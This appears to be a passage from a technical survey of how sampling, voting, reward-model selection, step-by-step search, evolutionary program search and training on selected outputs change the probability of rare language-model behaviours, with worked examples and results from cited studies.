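Voting works very well when the correct answer is the model's most likely answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 30% and no wrong answer has more than 10%, a large vote returns the correct answer almost every time. But if the correct answer has a probability of 1% and one wrong answer has 5%, a vote among 1,000 samples is almost never right, which makes it worse than a single sample. More samples make the model's most likely answer more certain to win, so they don't help when that answer is wrong.

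Low temperature has much the same effect, but voting has the advantage of counting together all the ways of writing the same answer.

Brown and colleagues showed that a selector can miss the correct answer on many problems for which the model has generated one. They tried three selectors on the MATH samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct: a majority vote, a reward model that picked the highest-scoring sample, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct sample (pass@k) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, or 126 of the 128 problems. The share answered correctly by the selector that improved the most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%, or 53 problems.

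According to Iyengar, a single sample from this model is right 27% of the time on average, so the selectors still added about 14 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the first 100 samples, and the next 9,900 added less than one point.

The vote plateaus because later samples mostly add correct answers that are too rare to win. The plateau in the reward model's choices comes from the limits of that particular reward model. Some of the correct answers it passed over were probably lucky guesses with poor reasoning, which a good selector might reject. But most of the correct solutions that Brown and colleagues read on easier problems were valid, so a better selector would have had sound reasoning to detect.

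Newer selectors do better on some subjects. Iyengar examined Weaver, a method that combines many reward models and language-model judges into one score, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right between 86% and 93% of the time with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% for answers selected by individual judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, worse than asking one judge once.

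### Why later successes are less trustworthy

For a single task, an accepted output is equally likely to be correct whether it comes on the first attempt or the thousandth. Across many tasks, though, outputs accepted later are less likely to be correct, because the tasks that still have no accepted output after many attempts are mostly hard ones.

Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with $p = 0.5$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.001$. The selector accepts every correct output and 1% of wrong ones. If it accepts an output on the first attempt, the task is probably easy, and the output is correct 97% of the time. If the first acceptance comes on the tenth attempt, the task is probably hard, and the output is correct 17% of the time.

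Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce a solution that passed an automatic check. Human experts and two language-model judges then graded solutions that had passed. The table gives the percentage of these solutions that each grader considered wrong.

| Attempts needed | Human experts | DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
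|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| 3–4 | 35.0 | 18.4 | 9.5 |
| 5–8 | 49.0 | 24.4 | 12.6 |

The experts marked nearly half of the solutions that took five to eight attempts as wrong. Both judges found the same trend, but one found only about half as many errors as the experts and the other about a quarter, so a developer who relied on them would underestimate the problem. The measurements are consistent with the prediction that false positives become more common with more attempts, but they stop at eight attempts and can't show how common false positives become after thousands.

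If a wrong output does harm, the system should eventually stop trying. Let a correct output be worth 1, a wrong one $-c$, and no output 0. Returning an accepted output is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% when $c = 4$. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an output accepted on the fourth attempt is correct 86% of the time, and one accepted on the fifth is correct 76% of the time. The system should therefore give up after four attempts, even if it has unlimited compute.

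Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits on HumanEval. With a cost of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models whose curves they show. With a high enough cost, it was best not to use the model at all. At lower costs, the limit varied a lot between models. False positives rose quickly with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for Code Llama, which could therefore benefit from many more attempts. The researchers found no intuitive reason for this difference.

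These limits depend on the original tests being weak. Better tests would raise them, and a proof checker has no such limit.

### Checking the same output more than once

A second check can greatly reduce false positives if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If each check has a false-positive rate of $10^{-3}$ and a system accepts only outputs that pass both, the combined rate is $10^{-6}$. For a behavior with $p = 10^{-4}$, this raises the share of accepted outputs that are correct from 9% to 99%. But if the same wrong outputs pass both checks, the second adds nothing. This happens when a system runs the same unit tests twice or, less obviously, when two language models accept the same bad argument.

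Iyengar works out when it helps to ask a language-model judge several times and go with the majority. Let $T_k$ be the chance that a majority of $k$ calls accepts a correct output, and $F_k$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Compared with a single call, $k$ calls lower the share of accepted outputs that are correct exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Repeated checking hurts if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This can happen because a majority vote among judge calls, like a vote among answers, makes the most likely result even more likely. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 75% of the time, a single call rejects it 25% of the time, but a majority vote over many calls almost never does.

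In one of Iyengar's examples, the judge accepts 60% of wrong answers on 75% of calls and the other 40% on 5% of calls. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a vote over many calls accepts 60%. Suppose the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, so voting doesn't change how many correct answers are accepted. If the model is right 40% of the time, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct from 56% to 50%. If the judge instead accepts each correct answer on 60% of calls, a vote over many calls accepts all of them, and the share rises from 46% to 53%, even though more wrong answers are accepted too.

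To see which case is more realistic, Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges and picked a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Increasing the calls from one to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The share of accepted answers that were correct fell on 61% of the problems, but the average hardly changed, and the system's success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, nine calls reduced false acceptances by a quarter, and the success rate rose by 1.2 points with four samples and 4.8 points with 64.

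So repeated checking wasted computation on MATH-500 but wasn't harmful, and it was useful on GPQA. The calculation assumes that the samples for a task are independent, so it doesn't cover systems that produce many near-copies of the same wrong answer.

### Reward over-optimization

As $n$ grows, the chance that best-of-n with a reward model returns a correct output approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the very highest scores. Most of these top-scoring outputs may be incorrect even if the reward model is reliable on nearly everything the language model writes.

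When n is large, best-of-n selection reliably finds rare outputs that the reward model scores highly, including bad outputs that get high scores by mistake. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. Best-of-100 returns such an output 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 9.5% of the time and best-of-10,000 63% of the time.

Researchers call the resulting loss of quality reward over-optimization. They had often noticed it but seldom measured it carefully, because that takes a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. They then ran best-of-n with a small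 reward model as the selector and scored the selected outputs with the gold model.

As $n$ increased, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. A simple formula fits the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$R$ is the improvement over a single sample, KL is the KL divergence between the selected outputs and ordinary samples, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then tested it up to $n$ = 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing than if they had chosen the formula after seeing all the data.

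The improvement is greatest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, the improvement declines slowly as $n$ increases. If the peak were at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, best-of-60,000 would still keep about two thirds of the greatest improvement, and it would take about 24 million samples to lose all of it.

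The gold score peaked higher when the reward model was larger or had more training data. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using a larger model to write the outputs made little difference to over-optimization. The larger model wrote better outputs and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

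Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores can't explain the decline. If the small model's score were the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score were also normally distributed, selection would favor outputs that the noise happened to raise as well as good ones. With equal variances, the gold score would rise only half as much as the small model's score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors either have a different distribution or are not independent of the outputs' quality. Their experiment can't show when people would have noticed a decline, because the gold model only imitates human judgment.

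### Why best-of-n degrades, and a remedy

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with a bound on how much true reward best-of-n can lose. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the difference between the reward model's score for an output and its true reward, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average of $\Delta^2$ over the model's ordinary samples. Since best-of-n makes no output more than $n$ times as likely, the average of $\Delta^2$ over the returned outputs is at most $n\varepsilon^2$. The average size of an error is never more than the square root of the average squared error, so

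$$E_{\text{best-of-}n}\,|\Delta| \le \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the full bound on the shortfall from a target distribution of good answers is

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

$C$ measures how hard the target's answers are to find. It is the target's probability divided by the model's, averaged over the target's answers. As $n$ grows, the term with $C$ shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer. The other term grows because the samples are more likely to include an answer that the reward model scores far too high. Huang and colleagues prove that for some combinations of model and reward model, the loss actually grows about as fast as $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$.

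Rare behaviors are the hardest case for any selection method. If the target consists of the model's own correct answers, and their total probability is $10^{-4}$, then $C$ is 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall below $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which here is $25\varepsilon$. So if the reward model has a root-mean-square error of only 0.01, the shortfall may reach a quarter of the whole scale with any selection method. The table for accept-or-reject selectors includes a similar case, in which the selector wrongly accepts one output in 10,000. Its root-mean-square error is also 0.01, and its success rate for a behavior this rare never exceeds 50%.

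Even with the best choice of $n$, the guaranteed loss for best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the theoretical limit shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches this limit up to a constant factor. It multiplies the probability of each output by

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

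where $\hat r(y)$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ is a setting that controls caution, and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The system first draws $n$ outputs to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through a set of samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to $w$, and it returns the first one it accepts.

Because scores have an upper limit, so does $w$. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, no output becomes more than 21 times as likely, however many samples the system draws. If the reward model badly overrates one output in 10,000, the system returns one of these outputs at most about 0.2% of the time. So for any fixed $\beta$, the guaranteed limit on the loss stops depending on $n$ once $n$ is large enough. Performance can still drop somewhat as $n$ grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

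The guarantee also limits how often the system returns correct outputs, especially rare ones. With $\beta = 0.05$, a correct output that appears once in 10,000 samples is returned at most 0.2% of the time. To return it reliably, a developer would have to lower $\beta$ to around $10^{-4}$, which removes the protection against equally rare mistakes. The best value of $\beta$ also depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers seldom know.

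Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with a budget of 8,192 samples. The table shows the percentage change in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, relative to a single sample.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, remedy | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
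| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Best-of-n with the smallest reward model made GSM8K answers worse than no selection, and the remedy prevented this. Many of the other differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favors the remedy, because the researchers used the best $\beta$ they found but did not tune $n$ for best-of-n. The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of method. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n still did much better than a single sample after 8,192 draws.

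The remedy may matter more on other tasks. These tests marked every answer right or wrong, and Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that case. They expect a larger difference between the two methods when the quality of a whole proof counts as well as its final answer.

A developer can also look for the best $n$ by experiment. This requires some answers whose correctness is already known, because the reward model's scores keep rising after the true quality has started to fall. Iyengar used such answers, typically 8 to 64 per task, to choose the number of samples, the models and the number of judge calls. On new tasks from the same benchmarks, the best version of this method for each benchmark came within 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight. The method predicted success less accurately when the system returned the highest-scoring output,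 because the result then depends on a few extreme scores that a small set of answers may not include.

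## Selecting step by step during generation

Best-of-n and rejection sampling select only among finished outputs, but a system can also select during generation. For example, it might draw 50 versions of the first step of a proof, keep one, draw 50 versions of the next step, keep one of those, and continue until the proof is complete. This takes about as much generation as 50 complete proofs, but it can produce proofs that best-of-50 would almost never produce.

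Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 1/10 if all the earlier steps are right. A complete sample is then correct once in $10^{20}$ draws (66 bits), and 50 complete samples contain a correct one with probability $5 \times 10^{-19}$. Now suppose a checker can recognize a correct step as soon as the model writes it. Fifty candidates for a step include at least one correct version 99.5% of the time, so the chance of getting through all 20 steps is

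$$\left(1 - 0.9^{50}\right)^{20} \approx 0.90$$

The model writes 1,000 steps in total, the length of 50 complete proofs.

A combination lock with 20 dials works the same way. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may need $10^{20}$ tries. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 200 tries are enough.

### How far step-by-step selection can raise a probability

Best-of-n can make an output at most $n$ times as likely. If a system draws $n$ candidates at every step and keeps one, that limit applies to each step separately. Multiplying over $T$ steps gives

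$$Q(y \mid x) \le \prod_{t=1}^{T} n\,P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = n^T\,P(y \mid x)$$

where $y_t$ is now the text of step $t$, and $Q$ is the probability that the system returns $y$. The same limit holds for a behavior. With 50 candidates at each of 20 steps, its probability can grow by a factor of up to $10^{34}$ (113 bits), compared with 50 (5.6 bits) for best-of-50.

Beirami and colleagues discuss a method that generates text in blocks of tokens, picking the best of $n$ candidates for each block. They note that this in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete texts, and they expect the KL divergence to grow in proportion to the number of selections.

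A small $n$ therefore no longer keeps harmful behavior rare. Choosing between two candidates at each of 30 steps takes only as much generation as two complete outputs, but it can make a behavior up to a billion times as likely.

Selection can still multiply the probability of any single step by at most $n$, so its benefit depends on how the improbability is spread across steps. If 19 steps of a proof are certain and the other has a probability of $10^{-20}$, 50 candidates per step do no better than 50 complete samples. If each of the 20 steps has a probability of 1/1,000, selection makes a correct proof about $6 \times 10^{33}$ times as likely, but only raises its probability from $10^{-60}$ to $6 \times 10^{-27}$. Step-by-step selection works well for long chains of moderately difficult steps, none much rarer than $1/n$, but does much less for a proof that depends on one very unusual idea.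 Dividing the idea into smaller steps would spread out the improbability, but then the checker would have to recognize a promising fragment of an idea.

### What the checker has to know

The perfect step checker in the proof example is a strong assumption. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, define the ideal score for an unfinished output. For tasks with right and wrong answers, it is the chance that the model, continuing from this point, will finish correctly:

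$$V(y_1, \dots, y_h) = P(\text{finished output is correct} \mid y_1, \dots, y_h)$$

If a system draws each step with probability proportional to the model's probability times this score, all its outputs are correct and appear in the same proportions as among the model's own correct samples. The time this takes depends on the largest factor by which any single step must become more likely, while the time for rejection sampling of whole outputs depends on the factor for the whole output. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the factor per step can be as low as 2 when the factor for an output of $H$ steps is $2^H$.

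Nobody knows these ideal scores, so developers train a model to estimate them. They often do this by having the language model complete many partial outputs and recording how often it succeeds. This works only if the language model succeeds fairly often. In the proof example, the chance of finishing correctly is $10^{-19}$ after a correct first step and zero after a wrong one, and developers cannot feasibly sample enough completions to tell the two apart.

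For behaviors this rare, the information must come from another source, such as people who label individual steps as right or wrong, or easier problems that the model can already solve. Formal proof software can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof.

### Beam search, tree search and particle resampling

Beam search keeps several partial outputs at once. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests a form in which the model writes $K$ candidates for the first step and a checker scores them. The program keeps the $b$ with the highest scores, the model writes $K/b$ continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until all $b$ outputs are complete. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) uses four continuations per partial output and up to 20 steps, with a blank line marking the end of each step.

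Beam search needs a checker that can rank partial outputs that have the same number of steps. If the checker ranks a promising partial output too low, the program may discard it and cannot return to it later.

Tree search keeps the branches it isn't currently extending so that it can go back to them. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested two forms of it in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. One of them, greedy best-first search, always extends the partial output with the highest score anywhere in the tree, so the checker's scores have to be comparable between short and long partial outputs.

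Monte Carlo tree search starts at the beginning of the output and follows promising branches, sometimes trying one it has rarely visited, then adds new steps where the branch ends. The model then completes the output, and the program adds the finished output's score to the average for every step that led to it. In Cinquin and colleagues' version, the checker scores only finished outputs, so the search doesn't depend on judgments of unfinished work, but the model has to generate many completions.

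Particle resampling, also called sequential Monte Carlo, selects at random instead of by strict ranking. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) applied it to mathematics problems. The program keeps $N$ partial outputs, called particles. The model adds a step to each, a checker scores them, and the program draws $N$ new particles from the old ones, with replacement, favoring high scores. If four particles have chances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being picked on each draw, the first receives 1.6 copies on average and the last 0.4. A good partial output that the checker scored too low can therefore survive.

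A ranking from the checker is not enough for this method, because the size of the difference between two scores determines how many copies each particle gets. If the software stores the text that particles share, generation takes no more computation than writing $N$ complete outputs. Some versions, such as the one in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), redraw the particles only when the weights become very unequal. *Power-SMC* applies the same technique to power sampling.

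### Comparisons with plain repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, using the same number of finished solutions for each. Beam search used more computation, because the model wrote eight candidates for every step that the program kept. They measured coverage and tried two kinds of checker: a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and a process reward model, which judges whether each step is correct. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage beam search gained or lost relative to repeated sampling on MATH problems, with DeepSeekMath 7B writing the solutions.

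| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, after training on levels 1–4 only | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Beam search was ahead everywhere with one solution but behind everywhere with 32. It generally fell further behind on harder problems, where search ought to be most useful. On GSM8K, the easier set, it ended up about 5 to 10 points behind.

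To find out why, the researchers took searches guided by the value model and completed each partial solution 4 or 16 times. They counted a partial solution as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the generating model had written viable candidates at some step and the program had discarded all of them. Some of these candidates may have counted as viable only because of lucky guesses, but the share is so large that poor selection was probably the main cause.

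Coverage is a demanding measure for beam search because its final solutions often share the same first steps, while repeated samples are independent. Cinquin and colleagues instead measured the accuracy of a single final answer on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and a process reward model from the same family. Best-of-8 was right 72.7% of the time, beam search about 72% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, although the searches generated considerably more text. Greedy best-first search was right only 46% to 48% of the time. At least one of eight ordinary samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the reward model sometimes failed to select a correct answer even from finished solutions.

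The checker's scores were less reliable for unfinished solutions. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps before the end. This matters for beam search because it relies on the checker most when the least of the solution has been written.

Particle resampling did better in Puri and colleagues' experiments. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved with a budget of 64 samples.

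| Model | One attempt | Best-of-n | Parallel beam search | Particle resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The last row uses the same language and reward models as Cinquin and colleagues' experiment, and it shows the smallest improvement over best-of-n. That language model already solved most of the problems in one attempt, which left less room for improvement. The larger budget and the random selection may also explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues found evidence that randomness helps. When they replaced strict ranking with random selection that favored high scores, the chance of keeping a viable partial solution rose by 1.6 to 11.8 points.

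These experiments used language models with at most 8 billion parameters, on problems the models often solved within a few samples. The results are weak evidence about behaviors as rare as the 20-step proof, which repeated sampling has no realistic chance of producing. For such behaviors, even a mediocre step checker might be a large improvement.

### How checking errors build up

In the proof example, suppose the checker accepts every correct step but also 1% of wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the accepted candidates. The system then keeps a correct step 91% of the time, and the chance of completing a correct proof falls from 90% to 17%. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong steps, only about one run in 380,000 succeeds.

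A reliable final check can make up for much of this. If each run succeeds 17% of the time, 17 runs have a 95% chance of producing a correct proof, and they take as much generation as 850 complete proofs. Even one success in 380,000 runs is far better than one in $10^{20}$ samples. But without a final check, the system would return a wrong proof most of the time.

Adding candidates can make selection errors more frequent. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes a search that always keeps the highest-scoring candidate when scores contain random noise. Suppose one good candidate's true score is higher than that of the bad ones by two standard deviations of the noise. It beats four bad candidates about 79% of the time but beats 49 only about 42% of the time, because noise usually gives at least one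 of the 49 a very high score. The paper's remedy is to keep partial solutions that score highly and also differ from one another, which improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average.

According to *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), process reward models can be overconfident. Even random resampling then gives most of the copies to a few particles, and the search becomes almost as greedy as strict ranking.

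Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, analyze how accurate the scores must be to reproduce a whole target distribution, such as the model's correct outputs. An accurate score for a partial output equals the average score of its continuations. If the two can differ by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, then in the worst case any method needs time that grows as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$ for an output of $T$ steps. Over 1,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, this is about $10^{27}$ for a 10% mismatch and about 2 for a 0.1% mismatch. If the mismatch shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, particle resampling needs time that grows only with the square of $T$.

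### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a system can tolerate larger errors if it can delete steps. In their example, a checker's scores arrive one step late. The scores can't help choose the current step, so a system that only moves forward does no better than the unguided model. But they reveal every bad step one step later, when a system that can go back could still delete it.

The VGB algorithm moves randomly through the tree of partial outputs, either adding a step or deleting the last one at each move. The weight for adding a particular step is the model's probability for it times the score of the longer output, and the weight for deleting is the score of the current output. If the scores are accurate, adding and deleting are equally likely. If the continuations score lower on average than the current output, deletion becomes more likely.

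Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the scores are always within a fixed factor of their ideal values and the checker judges finished outputs exactly, VGB can match the distribution of the model's correct outputs as closely as desired, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps. This is consistent with Zhu and Lu's result because the fixed-factor assumption rules out large errors that Zhu and Lu's condition allows. Their condition compares each score only with the scores one step later, so small mismatches can add up to an enormous error over a long output.

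The practical evidence for VGB is still limited. In one test, a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target distribution of test-case lengths better than forward-only sampling did (an error of 69.8 versus 92.2), but it was no better on the types of data in the tests. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the improvements require extra computation.

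### Evolutionary program search

Another way to avoid judging unfinished outputs is to make every intermediate output complete. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs this way, starting from a few simple ones. A language model receives some of the better programs and writes modified versions, an evaluation function runs and scores them, and the higher-scoring versions become the basis for further changes.

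Each program runs on its own, so the evaluator can score it exactly, without guessing the final result. But the evaluator has to give partial credit. If every imperfect program scores zero, the scores can't show which of two failures is closer to success.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied this method to the problem of putting as many ones as possible into a matrix without creating certain patterns. The problem suits the method because a computer can check for the patterns exactly and count the ones, so it can detect every improvement. The search used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modeled on AlphaEvolve, and produced new bounds.

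Such searches can need surprisingly few samples. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) collected 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve. Together, the runs made 18,400 calls to language models and produced 10,672 different programs. A typical run of 100 rounds made about 134 calls and produced about 100 programs. If those programs had been independent draws from the original prompt, selecting among them could have made any given program at most about 100 times as likely.

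A search can test many more candidates than it makes model calls. In one way of using AlphaEvolve, the model writes programs that search for a mathematical object, so one sampled program can test a great many candidates with little compute.

### Why feeding outputs back changes the probabilities

Evolutionary search gets most of its power from changing the prompt. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists what AlphaEvolve puts into each prompt: a description of the task, the program to improve, sometimes other earlier programs, and their scores. The model replies with edits instead of rewriting the whole program. If $x$ is the original prompt and $z$ is the added material, the model samples from $P(y \mid x, z)$ instead of $P(y \mid x)$. A program that is extremely improbable under the original prompt may be quite likely when the prompt contains a version that lacks only one improvement.

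Suppose a good program differs from the starting program by 25 improvements, and the model proposes the next one in a quarter of its samples. If the system adopts each improvement as soon as it appears, it needs 100 samples on average. If all 25 had to appear in a single sample, each with the same one-in-four chance, the probability would be $4^{-25}$, or about one in $10^{15}$.

The $n^T$ limit still holds for a simple search that draws $n$ new versions in each of $T$ rounds and keeps one, but the baseline is now a system that also feeds programs back without selecting among them. So the per-sample probability measured on the original prompt no longer limits what the search can find.

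Step-by-step selection loses its advantage when single changes stop raising the score. If a program improves only when three changes appear together, and each appears in a quarter of samples, the next improvement takes 64 samples on average instead of 4. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, notes that runs can get stuck in unproductive loops, where the score may rise slowly by chance without real progress.

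Keeping varied programs makes this less likely, because a lower-scoring program may be closer to the next improvement. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a comparison in which OpenEvolve divided its programs among three populations. It chose the program to modify and several reference programs from one population at a time. It also sorted programs by their features, so that different kinds could survive alongside the current best.

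## Training on selected outputs

Searching through samples doesn't change the model, so each query takes as much computation as the last. A developer can instead train the model on the outputs the selector picked. If the training works, a behavior that used to take thousands of samples to find appears in a single one. Power sampling achieves part of this effect without training, but it needs extra computation for every query.

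### Three training methods

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer draws many outputs, keeps those that pass the selector's test, and trains the model to predict them, using the same loss used in pretraining. The updated model can then generate the samples for another round.

Best-of-n distillation trains the model to match the distribution of outputs that best-of-n would return. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) combines two ways of doing this. In one, the model learns to predict the winners of best-of-n. In the other, it generates its own outputs, and training makes each more or less likely depending on how that output ranks among samples from the original model.

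Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards gives an output a reward of 1 if its answer is correct or its program passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. In GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, the model writes a group of outputs for each prompt. The program then compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

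Training makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and outputs with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one output in a group of eight succeeds, its $A_i$ is 2.6 and each failure has an $A_i$ of −0.4. If seven succeed, each success has an $A_i$ of only 0.4. A rare success therefore has a large effect on training, but a group of eight failures has no effect because all the rewards are the same.

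Sessa and colleagues show that, when ties are negligible, best-of-n is the exact solution to a reinforcement learning problem. The reward for an output is $\log Q$, where $Q$ is the share of the original model's outputs that score lower than it. The penalty is $1/(n-1)$ times the KL divergence from the original model, so a larger $n$ means a weaker penalty.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on successful outputs, while reinforcement learning also uses failed ones. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on factual questions that the models had to answer without written reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, one of their test sets, under greedy decoding.

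| Model | Before training | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 | 25.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 27.0 | 34.1 |

Learning from failures is probably not enough on its own. Another method learned from both right and wrong answers but used a fixed set of outputs instead of fresh samples from the updated model, and it improved these scores by at most 1.5 points.

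### An idealized example

Suppose a behavior has a per-sample probability of one in a million, and the selector ranks it above everything else. In each round, the system runs best-of-64, and training then copies the resulting distribution perfectly into the model. As Sessa and colleagues point out, best-of-n applied to a best-of-n distribution is the same as best-of-$n^2$ applied to the original, because the winner among 64 group winners is the best of all 4,096 samples. After $M$ rounds the probability is therefore

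$$p_M = 1-(1-p_0)^{64^M}$$

| Round | Probability before | Probability after | Average draws for one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ | $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.004 | 15,600 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.23 | 245 |
| 4 | 0.23 | over 0.9999999 | 4 |

Four rounds have the same effect as best-of-16,777,216 on the original model, and afterwards each query needs only one sample. If the selector favored outputs with a particular mistake, the same four rounds would put that mistake in nearly every output.

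The assumption of perfect copying obscures the main difficulty, which is the number of draws needed (last column). A model can learn the behavior from selected outputs only if at least one of them shows it. With 64 draws on a single prompt, the chance that any draw shows it is 0.006%. Otherwise, training on the selected output does not make the behavior more likely. The first round therefore needs about $1/p$ draws, or a million, to contain one instance on average, and three million for a 95% chance of at least one. Dividing the draws into groups of 64 doesn't change this. The other three rounds together need fewer than 16,000 draws, so the first accounts for more than 98% of the total.

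A developer can spread the million draws across many prompts, such as 100 draws on each of 10,000 prompts, provided that what the model learns on one prompt carries over to the others. If $p$ varies between prompts, the expected number of successes depends on the average $p$, and most of the first successes will come from the easiest prompts.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually needs more than one round. One round would be enough if the pass-or-fail test were perfect and the model copied the accepted outputs perfectly, because every accepted output would show the behavior. But if a million draws yield only one success, a model trained on that single text may memorize it. Further rounds supply more varied examples.

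Several rounds of distillation with a small n can also work better than one round with a large n. In summarization experiments, Sessa and colleagues repeatedly distilled best-of-2 or best-of-4, each time starting from the latest model. The reward kept rising, while single runs aimed at best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 leveled off, sooner for smaller n. At a given KL divergence, repeated distillation reached about the same reward as the single runs.

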